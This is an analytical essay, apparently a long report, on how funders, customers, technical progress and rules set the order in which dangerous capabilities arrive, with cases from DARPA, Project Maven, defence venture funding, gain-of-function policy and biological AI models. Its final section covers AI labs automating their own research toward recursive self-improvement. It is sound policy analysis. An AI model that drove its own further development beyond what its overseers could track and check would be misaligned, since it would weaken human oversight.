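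The timetable made things worse. Clint Kelly, who managed the military projects, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, and added about 20% to their answers. He later settled for a little less, but the researchers still thought it was too much. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to give public demonstrations on fixed dates, so its engineers used whatever would pass the next test. One of their road-following programs assumed that the road was flat. University researchers were supposed to try riskier ideas on the vehicle, but Martin Marietta was usually using it to rehearse.

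In November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 km/h on a road and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The army had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles and showed little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project the following April.

This is an imperfect test of whether money is enough. The vehicle's first phase cost a little over $13 million, about 1.3% of Strategic Computing's total spending, although DARPA paid for much of the vision research separately. Budget cuts hit the programme in 1986 and 1987, its managers kept leaving, and laboratories wrote incompatible software. Steadier funding and better management would probably have produced a better vehicle, but they would hardly have produced the computers of 2005.

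The navy's project went better partly because it had a committed customer. Officers at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters set the requirements and tested each version on real data. But the air force also strongly supported its pilot's assistant, and that project still fell short. Planning from known facts about ships was easier for 1980s software than following a pilot's speech and intentions in a noisy cockpit. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed it to go."

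### The desert races

In 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of having a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. As part of its response, DARPA held the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles with a $1 million prize. Fifteen vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and the best covered 7.5 miles of the 142-mile course. DARPA doubled the prize for the 2005 race, and 195 teams applied. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry won with an average speed of 19 miles an hour.

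DARPA got far more work than it paid for. DARPA (2006) told Congress that teams couldn't charge their expenses to a government contract, so they had to find the money elsewhere. The 43 teams that reached the semi-final had more than 1,000 members in total, so the prize money came to less than $2,000 per member. DARPA also paid to run the event, but it didn't have to pay for the vehicles that failed.

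Members of the race teams then helped start the driverless car industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson, from Carnegie Mellon University's team, later ran it.

The $2 million prize had advantages that the $1 billion Strategic Computing programme lacked. It came two decades later, when computers were vastly better and satellite navigation could locate a vehicle. The task was also narrower, since DARPA gave teams the exact route two hours before the start and there was no ordinary traffic to avoid. Some of the expertise came from Strategic Computing itself. Carnegie Mellon had built a driverless van for that programme and kept improving its successors after the army's vehicle was cancelled. William Whittaker, whose laboratory was to convert the original van, led the university's desert teams, which came second and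 third in 2005.

Better computers can't fully explain the improvement, however. Computers hardly changed in the 19 months between the two races, yet the best distance rose from 7.5 miles to the full 132. The teams had learned from a public failure, and each was building a whole vehicle, so nobody had to combine parts from a dozen laboratories. DARPA also didn't care which method won. Competition and experience seem to have mattered a great deal once the technology was nearly ready.

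The military benefit was much smaller. DARPA (2014) wrote that the effects of its races were hard to quantify, and its military examples were vehicles still under development. The armed forces fell far short of Congress's target for 2015. DARPA had paid for a demonstration, but the company that spent the most on turning it into a service wanted to carry passengers.

### Telling researchers what to propose

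An agency can also steer research through the wording of its funding calls. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined Pentagon calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023 and found that the Pentagon often asked for military relevance even in calls for "basic research". One call offered basic research funding for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". They argue that such calls draw academics into military work while letting them think of it as pure science. That is plausible, especially at Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. But a call for proposals shows only what an agency hopes to fund, not whether anyone built or used the result.

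The US Air Force has provided better evidence on wording, because for a while it ran two kinds of competition at the same time under a federal programme that gives research contracts to small businesses. In the conventional competitions, the air force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the air force might need.

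*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a contract before. Three officials scored each proposal, and the budget determined how many won. Firms just above the cutoff are therefore very similar to those just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

| | Specified topics | Open topics |
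|---|---|---|
| Size of first award | About $150,000 over nine months | About $50,000 over three months |
| Chance of a later defence contract outside the programme | No significant effect | Up 11.4 percentage points |
| Chance of later venture funding | No effect | Up about 12 points |
| Chance of a later patent | No positive effect | Up 8.9 points |
| Chance of more awards from the same programme | Up, on weak evidence | No effect |

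The open awards were a third of the size and had much larger effects. Fewer than one firm in ten in the sample later raised venture money, so an increase of 12 percentage points is very large. Howell and colleagues think a small award lets a start-up show investors that a customer with an enormous budget is interested, which would mean that the investors are following the military's lead.

Open competitions attracted younger firms, many of them near Silicon Valley, which could have explained the difference. The researchers looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before trying an open one. Winning an open award still raised these firms' chances of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points, but the effect on venture funding was no longer statistically clear. The main estimates are imprecise, and one of the researchers worked for the air force.

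The more serious limitation is that Howell and colleagues counted any later defence contract outside the programme as adoption, even if it was for a different product. Such a contract shows that the military was willing to pay the firm, but not that soldiers used the product or that it worked.

### Project Maven

The history of Project Maven suggests that one supplier's refusal matters little when the buyer is determined. The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google was one of its contractors. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract. Project Ploughshares' *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* reports that the contract expired in 2019. Palantir, a data company backed early on by the CIA's investment fund, took over much of the work. In 2024 the army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million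 for the system.

Google's withdrawal may have delayed the Pentagon, but there is little sign that the delay lasted years. The Pentagon had the money, and other companies wanted the work. The outcome could have been different if Google had been the only company able to do it.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target.

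One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children, and the role of AI in it is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

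These accounts could be partly compatible. Outdated information about a building can mislead an officer with or without software, and a system that speeds up targeting leaves less time to notice the mistake. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven recommended the school as a target, or whether anyone would have caught the error if targeting had been slower.

If a person approves each strike, Maven isn't an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. It may still be the most important military use of AI so far, and the defence budget paid for most of it. Palantir had been listed since 2020, so venture funds weren't paying for its work on Maven by the time of the war.

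### How much venture investors put into defence

Venture money matters more for newer firms that make drones, unmanned boats and the software that controls them. Estimates of the total vary about fivefold, mostly because databases use different definitions of a defence company. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports figures from PitchBook and CB Insights, and *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (Tech Times, 2026) reports figures from Crunchbase.

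| Database | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | Venture deals, including firms that sell mainly to civilians but have defence uses | $27.2bn | $49.1bn | |
| CB Insights | Equity funding under its own classification, also including firms with civilian uses | $7.3bn | $17.9bn | |
| Crunchbase | Military, national security and law enforcement start-ups | $2.8bn to $3.8bn | $9.6bn | $14.6bn by the end of May |

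All three counts rose steeply in 2025. A company that sells most of its satellite images to farmers could be in PitchBook's total but not in Crunchbase's, so the narrower counts are a better guide to money meant for weapons, though they also include funding for many products that harm nobody.

A few firms account for much of the growth. By CB Insights' count, American defence start-ups raised $14.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as the year before, though the number of deals rose only 30%. The average deal therefore more than doubled in size, to about $92 million. Anduril, which makes drones and the software that connects them to sensors and other weapons, raised $5 billion in May 2026, about a third of Crunchbase's total for the first five months of the year.

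### Do investors create the demand?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks venture capital is changing what armies want. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, argues that venture capital depends on very fast growth and on disrupting existing markets. A start-up that sells to the military can grow that fast only if the military buys quickly and in bulk. According to Inkstick's *When Venture Capital Meets the Defense Industry*, Schwarz describes how investors use lobbying, legislation and "mythmaking" to bring that about. For example, investors say that bureaucracy is the military's main problem, or that the traditional contractors' products are out of date.

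The anthropologist Roberto González argued in 2024 that products designed for a quick return on venture capital are likely to be expensive and unreliable in real combat. The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) predicts that new weapons will create demand for battlefields to test them on. This prediction needs much stronger evidence than a rise in investment, because it implies that investors' interests make wars more likely.

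Schwarz's argument is easier to support. Developing and testing a weapon properly can take longer than a venture fund can wait, and the fund loses only its stake if the weapon kills the wrong people. There is also some evidence of unready products. In April 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that many American start-ups' drones had performed poorly in Ukraine, where they were expensive, prone to faults and vulnerable to Russian jamming.

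Supporters of the start-ups reply that the old system was failing. A traditional contractor usually waits for the military to write a detailed requirement, and the Pentagon often repays its costs, so it has less reason to be quick or cheap. A start-up can develop a product with investors' money and then offer it for sale, so taxpayers don't pay for the failures. Tech Times reports that in an American exercise in spring 2026, companies that had never used Anduril's software connected their own equipment to it within hours, rather than the usual weeks or months. Connecting equipment quickly is useful, but it doesn't show that the equipment works against an enemy who is trying to jam it.

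Ukraine is the supporters' best example, and it shows a real need. Cheap drones have destroyed tanks that cost thousands of times as much. But small Ukrainian manufacturers made most of those drones, often with Chinese parts, and sold them to the Ukrainian government and to volunteers raising money for particular units. The war is strong evidence for buying cheap drones in large numbers and getting soldiers' feedback within days, but weaker evidence for a company valued at $61 billion, as Anduril was in May 2026.

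The air force study is consistent with both sides of this argument. In an open competition, companies tell the military what it needs. Howell and colleagues see that as a way for the military to learn about technology it didn't know existed. Schwarz would presumably see it as investor-backed companies choosing what the military buys. Deciding between these views would require tracking the products after the sale to find out how many were still in use a few years later and how often they failed.

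### Which came first, the money or the war?

Crunchbase's totals give a rough timeline of investment in defence start-ups, which rose from $1.6 billion in 2020 to $3.9 billion in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Investment stayed between $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, during nearly three years of heavy drone warfare, and rose sharply only after that.

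The early rise probably had little to do with defence in particular, since 2021 was a record year for venture investment of all kinds. Investment then stayed flat in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that seeing drones destroy tanks was not enough to persuade investors. Rising interest rates explain part of the delay, because they held back all venture investment in those years. But the later surge also coincided with larger military budgets in Europe and the Pentagon's first separate budget request for autonomy. In March 2026 the army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and the company's $5 billion funding round followed two months later.

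Most of the venture money therefore seems to have followed the prospect of large contracts. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights told Ruitenberg that Ukraine had fundamentally changed how investors saw defence. That may well be true, but investors seem to have waited for governments to change their budgets before investing heavily.

Some investors did come early, including Anduril's first backers, who invested when the company started in 2017. That was two years before its first federal contract, as dated by Howell and colleagues, and five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They were taking a risk on the company but not on whether armies wanted drones, because the United States had been using armed ones since 2001. Without those investors, the Pentagon would probably still be buying large numbers of autonomous weapons by now, though it might have started a year or two later and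 bought from different companies.

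## What do grants produce in biology, where customers are few?

Unlike drones, biological weapons have no lawful buyers. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Yet governments pay for a great deal of research into dangerous diseases, because scientists need it to design vaccines and prepare for epidemics. *The Direction of Biomedical Science* (Myers, 2016) reports that public funders worldwide spent about $100 billion on biomedical research in 2012, while private firms spent about $168 billion. Grant-makers will also pay for slow work like the twelve-year laboratory project that the venture fund refused in the earlier example.

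A dangerous result with no buyer can remain a demonstration for decades. In 2005 American scientists, some of them government employees, rebuilt the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic to learn why it had been so deadly. There is no public evidence that anyone has since used it outside a laboratory. But other people can copy what grant-funded scientists publish.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

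Grant-makers can influence which capabilities come first only if scientists will change topics for money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how willing they are, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists normally propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a topic it wants studied.

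Myers paired each of these special calls with about 140,000 scientists who might have applied, giving 20 million possible applications. A program compared the wording of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, giving more weight to rare terms. Myers then estimated how much the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with the similarity to past work, after adjusting for the number of rivals a scientist could expect. The ratio of the two effects shows how much more money a call must offer to attract scientists whose past work is less similar to it.

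Even a modest change in a scientist's research direction is expensive. Getting a scientist to switch to a topic one standard deviation less similar to their current work takes about four times as much expected funding. The figure is an extra $1 million a year in the working paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces. In an example from Myers's online appendix, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need roughly that fourfold increase to choose a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV over one for dengue.

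These figures imply an ordinary grant of about $333,000 a year. A funder with $40 million a year could therefore pay for about 120 scientists to continue in their own direction, or about 30 to change direction slightly. The exact price of that change is uncertain, partly because shared vocabulary is a crude measure of scientific similarity. Similarity mattered between three and nine times as much as money in the appendix's checks that put the two on a common scale.

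Steering scientists with targeted grants may still be worth the extra expense, because Myers found that the winners' extra output might more than cover it. But *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the working paper, reports that many of them went back to their old subjects when the grant ended. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also found that scientists face a penalty for changing direction, whatever their field or source of funding.

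A grant-maker that wants more work on detecting outbreaks, for example, would therefore do better to train new scientists than to tempt established ones away from riskier research. Scientists' reluctance to change subject also matters when a funder wants to stop a line of research, because those who lose a grant will probably look for another funder before another topic.

### US funding rules since 2014

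Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen (a disease-causing organism) new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or infect a new host. Scientists do it to predict how diseases might evolve and to design vaccines. But the altered pathogen could escape, or someone could misuse the results.

The American government has mostly controlled this research by deciding what it will pay for. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 NIH projects, though the agency later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review system, in which health department officials weighed a project's risks and benefits before the NIH could fund it. The officials saw only the projects that the NIH sent them. By early 2023 they had reviewed three, according to the Government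 Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and asked for a new policy within 120 days. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so critics think the suspension stopped a lot of research that was unlikely to cause a pandemic.

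The United States Government (2026) took more than a year to produce the new policy, which it published in July. The policy bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the result could do serious damage to society. It also bars the revival of extinct pathogens, which would rule out repeating the work on the 1918 virus. An independent body reviews projects that might break these rules. Scientists or universities that break them can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

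NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. Some scientists who wanted tighter rules are still unhappy with it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for them, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax as well as too strict, because so much depends on how officials interpret it. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

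The policy is still being implemented in late 2026. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Meanwhile, the NIH has been adding conditions to individual programmes. In October it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction that researchers said conflicted with the network's purpose (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*, 2026).

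Because these rules are conditions on federal money, they have much less force over anyone who doesn't take it. Universities depend heavily on the NIH and must now report privately funded work of this kind every year. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would need a new law. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns is involved. The ban applies once a federally funded scientist proposes to make the design in a laboratory.

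### Did the work stop or move?

The best study of withdrawn funding is *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012). In August 2001, President Bush limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. The paper tracked US and foreign papers that cited the field's founding work and compared them with papers that cited early work on RNA interference, another new field that the limits didn't affect.

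American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years or so, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities found other money, and others kept going by working with foreign partners. The funder's withdrawal therefore delayed the work by a few years and shifted it toward richer universities and other countries.

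Funding limits on dangerous pathogen research would probably be harder to get around than limits on stem cell research. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to get around a limit most easily when the field is exciting, other funders are available and most scientists disagree with the limit. Stem cell research met all three conditions. Experts on dangerous pathogens disagree about the restrictions, few private donors want to pay for the work, and the secure laboratories it requires are expensive.

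Events after 2014 fit that expectation, although nobody has studied them as carefully. One of the best-known projects, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's influenza research at the University of Wisconsin, could not resume until 2019, after the new review system had approved it. No other funder publicly paid for the same experiments in the meantime. Laboratories in other countries may have done similar work, so this is better evidence about one project than about the whole field.

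Other funding can let research avoid a review as well as keep it going. In 2022 scientists at Boston University tested a laboratory-made hybrid of two versions of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it hadn't needed to tell the NIH beforehand because it had paid for the experiments itself, although NIH grants had supported some of the tools. The university's biosafety committee and the city had approved the work. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to report such an experiment, but it still wouldn't need federal permission to fund it with its own money.

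### Who paid for three biological AI models

Companies, venture funds and donors have all funded AI models trained on biological data. Google DeepMind used Google's profits to build AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, raised $142 million from venture funds, Amazon and Nvidia, and released ESM3, which designs new proteins. The Arc Institute, a California non-profit that launched with $650 million from donors, led the development of Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA, and Nvidia contributed computing and engineers.

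| Model | Main funder | Data left out for safety | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Google | None that explains its main limits | A website at first; academics could later request the model |
| ESM3 (2024) | Venture funds | Viruses and listed toxins, from the open version | A small version to download; larger ones on the company's servers |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Donors | Viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Anyone can download the model, data and code |

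The type of funder explains access to the models fairly well. Both companies hoped to earn money from drug discovery and kept their best model to themselves, at least at first, while the Arc Institute had nothing to sell and released everything for free. DeepMind consulted more than 50 specialists, including biosecurity experts, before releasing AlphaFold 3, but it also had a sufficient commercial reason to keep the model from competitors, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using it to design drugs.

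Funding explains the missing data less well, since a venture-backed firm and a non-profit made much the same choice. The kind of model seems to matter more. ESM3 and Evo 2 can generate new biological sequences, whereas AlphaFold mainly predicts the shape of an existing one. AlphaFold's public database did leave out viral proteins, but its makers said this was because many viruses produce several proteins as one long chain, which the database couldn't handle properly.

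Leaving data out is also a weak safeguard for a model that anyone can download, because other people can train it further. Most developers don't do even that. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Academic groups with grants built many of these tools. American funding rules do little to change this, because they don't restrict computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will instead monitor the use of AI in biology.

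### Biology in general-purpose models

General-purpose models are evidence against the idea that grants or customers decide which AI capabilities arrive in biology. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI had trained o3 mainly to reason, write and program, so its skill in virology looks like a by-product capability.

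Drug companies and students pay for help with ordinary biology, and a model that can explain why a harmless experiment failed can often explain why a dangerous one did. But no sizeable group of customers was asking for help with dangerous experiments.

The companies started adding safeguards soon afterwards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters for dangerous biological requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it hadn't established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. In one of its tests, people who used a version of the model without safeguards wrote plans that scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. OpenAI added similar protections to its ChatGPT agent in July, and Google said in August that one of its Gemini models might be close to Google's warning level.

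These safeguards mostly protect outsiders and annoy some paying customers by blocking legitimate questions, so a simple version of the customer view wouldn't predict them. The companies had selfish reasons to add them, because a disaster traced to a chatbot could ruin its maker, but they acted before any such disaster and mostly without being legally required to. The protection is limited to models that companies run on their own servers, because users can strip safeguards from models they download.

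### Customers, laboratory skill or rules

A chatbot that scores well on written tests may not help a novice grow a virus. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting ordinary laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and the others had the internet alone. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

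The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true effect could be anywhere from a modest hindrance to a 2.6-fold improvement. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably better. The trial is still the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that at the time a lack of practical skill was a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge.

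Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It planned to use them itself, so it didn't need a customer, and the authorities mostly overlooked it until it was too late. It had money and scientifically trained members, but its biological attacks had no known victims. It killed people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

Biological weapons have few customers, so venture funds don't back them and no company improves them year after year, as companies do with drones. That surely reduces the number of people trying to develop them. But a single group that wants to cause a catastrophe doesn't need a market, so the lack of customers offers little protection against the worst case. The American funding rules have a similar weakness. They may stop a university laboratory from producing a dangerous result that others could copy, but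 they don't reach a group that secretly funds its own work.

A lack of laboratory skill is probably the biggest obstacle for small groups, but governments can hire skilled people. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme, so a rule without inspections clearly wasn't enough. Most governments seem to have held back mainly because they don't much want a weapon that could infect their own population, and partly because the treaty makes it harder to change their minds.

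Laboratory skill is also the obstacle AI is most likely to weaken, through better advice and more automated equipment. Repeating the Active Site trial with late-2026 models would be the quickest way to find out how much of an obstacle it still is.

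## What this implies for the order in which dangerous capabilities arrive

The largest source of money in AI is now businesses that want AI to write software and do long tasks without supervision. Few of them intend to pay for dangerous capabilities, but their spending also makes models better at finding software flaws and may speed up the research that leads to every later capability.

### Customers are taking over from investors

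Judging by Anthropic's accounts, customers have largely replaced investors as the main source of funding, despite the large sums investors put in during 2026. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and sold about $81 billion of them, which the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. OpenAI had closed a private round of $122 billion in March.

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue, down from about $2 in the first half of 2025. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company still held more than $130 billion at the end of June, only about $10 billion less than the total it had raised.

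Investors' money still matters as a reserve. Fried puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion and reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Even the lower estimate equals nine and a half years of revenue at that rate, and few suppliers would sign such contracts with a company that had no savings.

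OpenAI's revenue is smaller than Anthropic's but growing fast. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes *Financial Times* figures for annualised revenue of over $40 billion for OpenAI in August and $65 billion for Anthropic in July.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a full breakdown of what customers use its models for. The best estimate of spending on coding comes from the venture firm Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. By September, businesses were spending on AI applications at a rate of $77.3 billion a year, including $34 billion on coding. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together took $24 billion, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. The $24 billion is about a fifth of what businesses pay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in total, and it excludes independent coding tools, whose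 makers often pay the same companies for models.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Its survey covered nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to Rojas (2026) in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. An outside estimate is similar. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, in *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2%* (2026), put Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $15.1 billion in August, a little under a quarter of Anthropic's July rate, and reported that growth had slowed sharply.

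Agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, increase the revenue from each customer. Answering a chatbot question takes little computing, while an agent can keep working, and adding to the bill, after the user has left. Menlo reports that agents account for 80% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, so the company earns more if its models can do longer jobs.

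The companies' stated aims match these incentives. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026), describes its goal as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic wants millions of copies of Claude to handle assignments that last for weeks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics. It notes that companies had explicitly targeted both, and that a computer can easily check whether an answer is right.

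### How coding revenue speeds up AI research

Software developers pay an AI company to use its coding model, and the company spends much of that revenue on computing. It trains the next model on programming tasks that a computer can mark. Its researchers then use the new model to write and run experiments, which may lead to a still better model sooner than they could have built one without it. That model brings in more revenue, and the cycle repeats.

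Anthropic describes this as a plan. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls the final stage, when models could build and train their successors, "closing the loop". By then, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. In September, the company said Claude led about a quarter of the work on its next models, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the share prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

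Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

If AI makes the tasks it helps with 8 times as fast (s = 8), it would have to help with about 57% of the work to double the overall pace of research. Even if AI did that 57% instantly, research would be only about 2.3 times as fast as before, because people would still do the other 43% at the old speed. How much more the loop can speed up research therefore depends on the work AI still does badly.

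At the moment, judgement seems to be arriving later than skill at tasks with checkable answers. METR tests models on tasks that people have also attempted and reports a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. Those tasks mostly involve software and have answers that the testers can check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were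 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR has also looked inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities have been advancing at about twice their earlier pace since October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. This is compatible with the ceiling in the formula, because a ceiling may be hard to see until researchers get close to it.

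The doubling is hard for outsiders to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. "Twice as fast" also assumes that a step on the capability scale is the same size at the top as at the bottom. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that such scores can rank models but can't measure the distance between them.

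Anthropic seems unsure how fast its research is progressing. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company admitted in an amended prospectus that it had previously failed to notice large speed-ups in its research promptly. The company said no existing model had crossed its threshold for explosive AI-driven progress, but that it might soon reach that threshold. A prospectus is partly an advertisement, and companies also list risks broadly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But the admission about missed speed-ups seems unlikely to be meant as promotion.

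If the loop closes, the order in which capabilities arrive will matter less because the gaps between them will shrink. In the first section's example, a virus arrived six years after a trading algorithm, and doubling all work cut the gap to three years. A tenfold increase would cut it to about seven months. Governments would have little time to learn from one capability before the next arrived.

### Scoring six capabilities

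We can compare the four views more directly by scoring the same capabilities on one question for each view. The questions are whether the private payoff is quick, whether a buyer can pay, whether the skill comes with general-purpose models at no extra cost, and whether rules allow its main users to use it. A score of 2 means yes, 1 means partly and 0 means no.

| Capability | Quick payoff | Buyer | Free with general models | Rules allow it | Total | First routine use |
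|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | By 1987 |
| Tracking people | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | About 2013 |
| Selecting military targets | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | By 2024 |
| Finding software flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2025 |
| Automating AI research | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2026, in part |
| Designing biological agents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | None known |

Some of these scores are debatable. A general-purpose model gets 1 for trading because it can write a trading program, but so can every rival's model. It also gets 1 for tracking people and selecting targets because both need data the model lacks, such as a database of faces or a drone feed. Rules get 1 for software flaws because most countries let people test their own systems but forbid breaking into anyone else's. The last row covers only agents meant to harm people, and drug design would score much higher.

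The date for finding military targets is February 2024, when American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria hit targets that an officer said AI had helped to find. The date for tracking people is when the records of Chinese police contracts begin.

Six capabilities make 15 pairs. A view gets a pair right if it puts the two in the order they came into use.

| View | Order it predicts | Right | Wrong | Tied |
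|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders decide (quick payoff) | Trading, flaws and AI research; then tracking and targets; then biology | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Customers decide (buyer) | All the others together; then biology | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Technical progress decides (free with general models) | Flaws and AI research; then everything else | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Rules decide (rules allow it) | Trading, targets and AI research; then tracking and flaws; then biology | 8 | 3 | 4 |
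| All four, equally weighted | AI research; trading and flaws; targets; tracking; biology | 7 | 7 | 1 |

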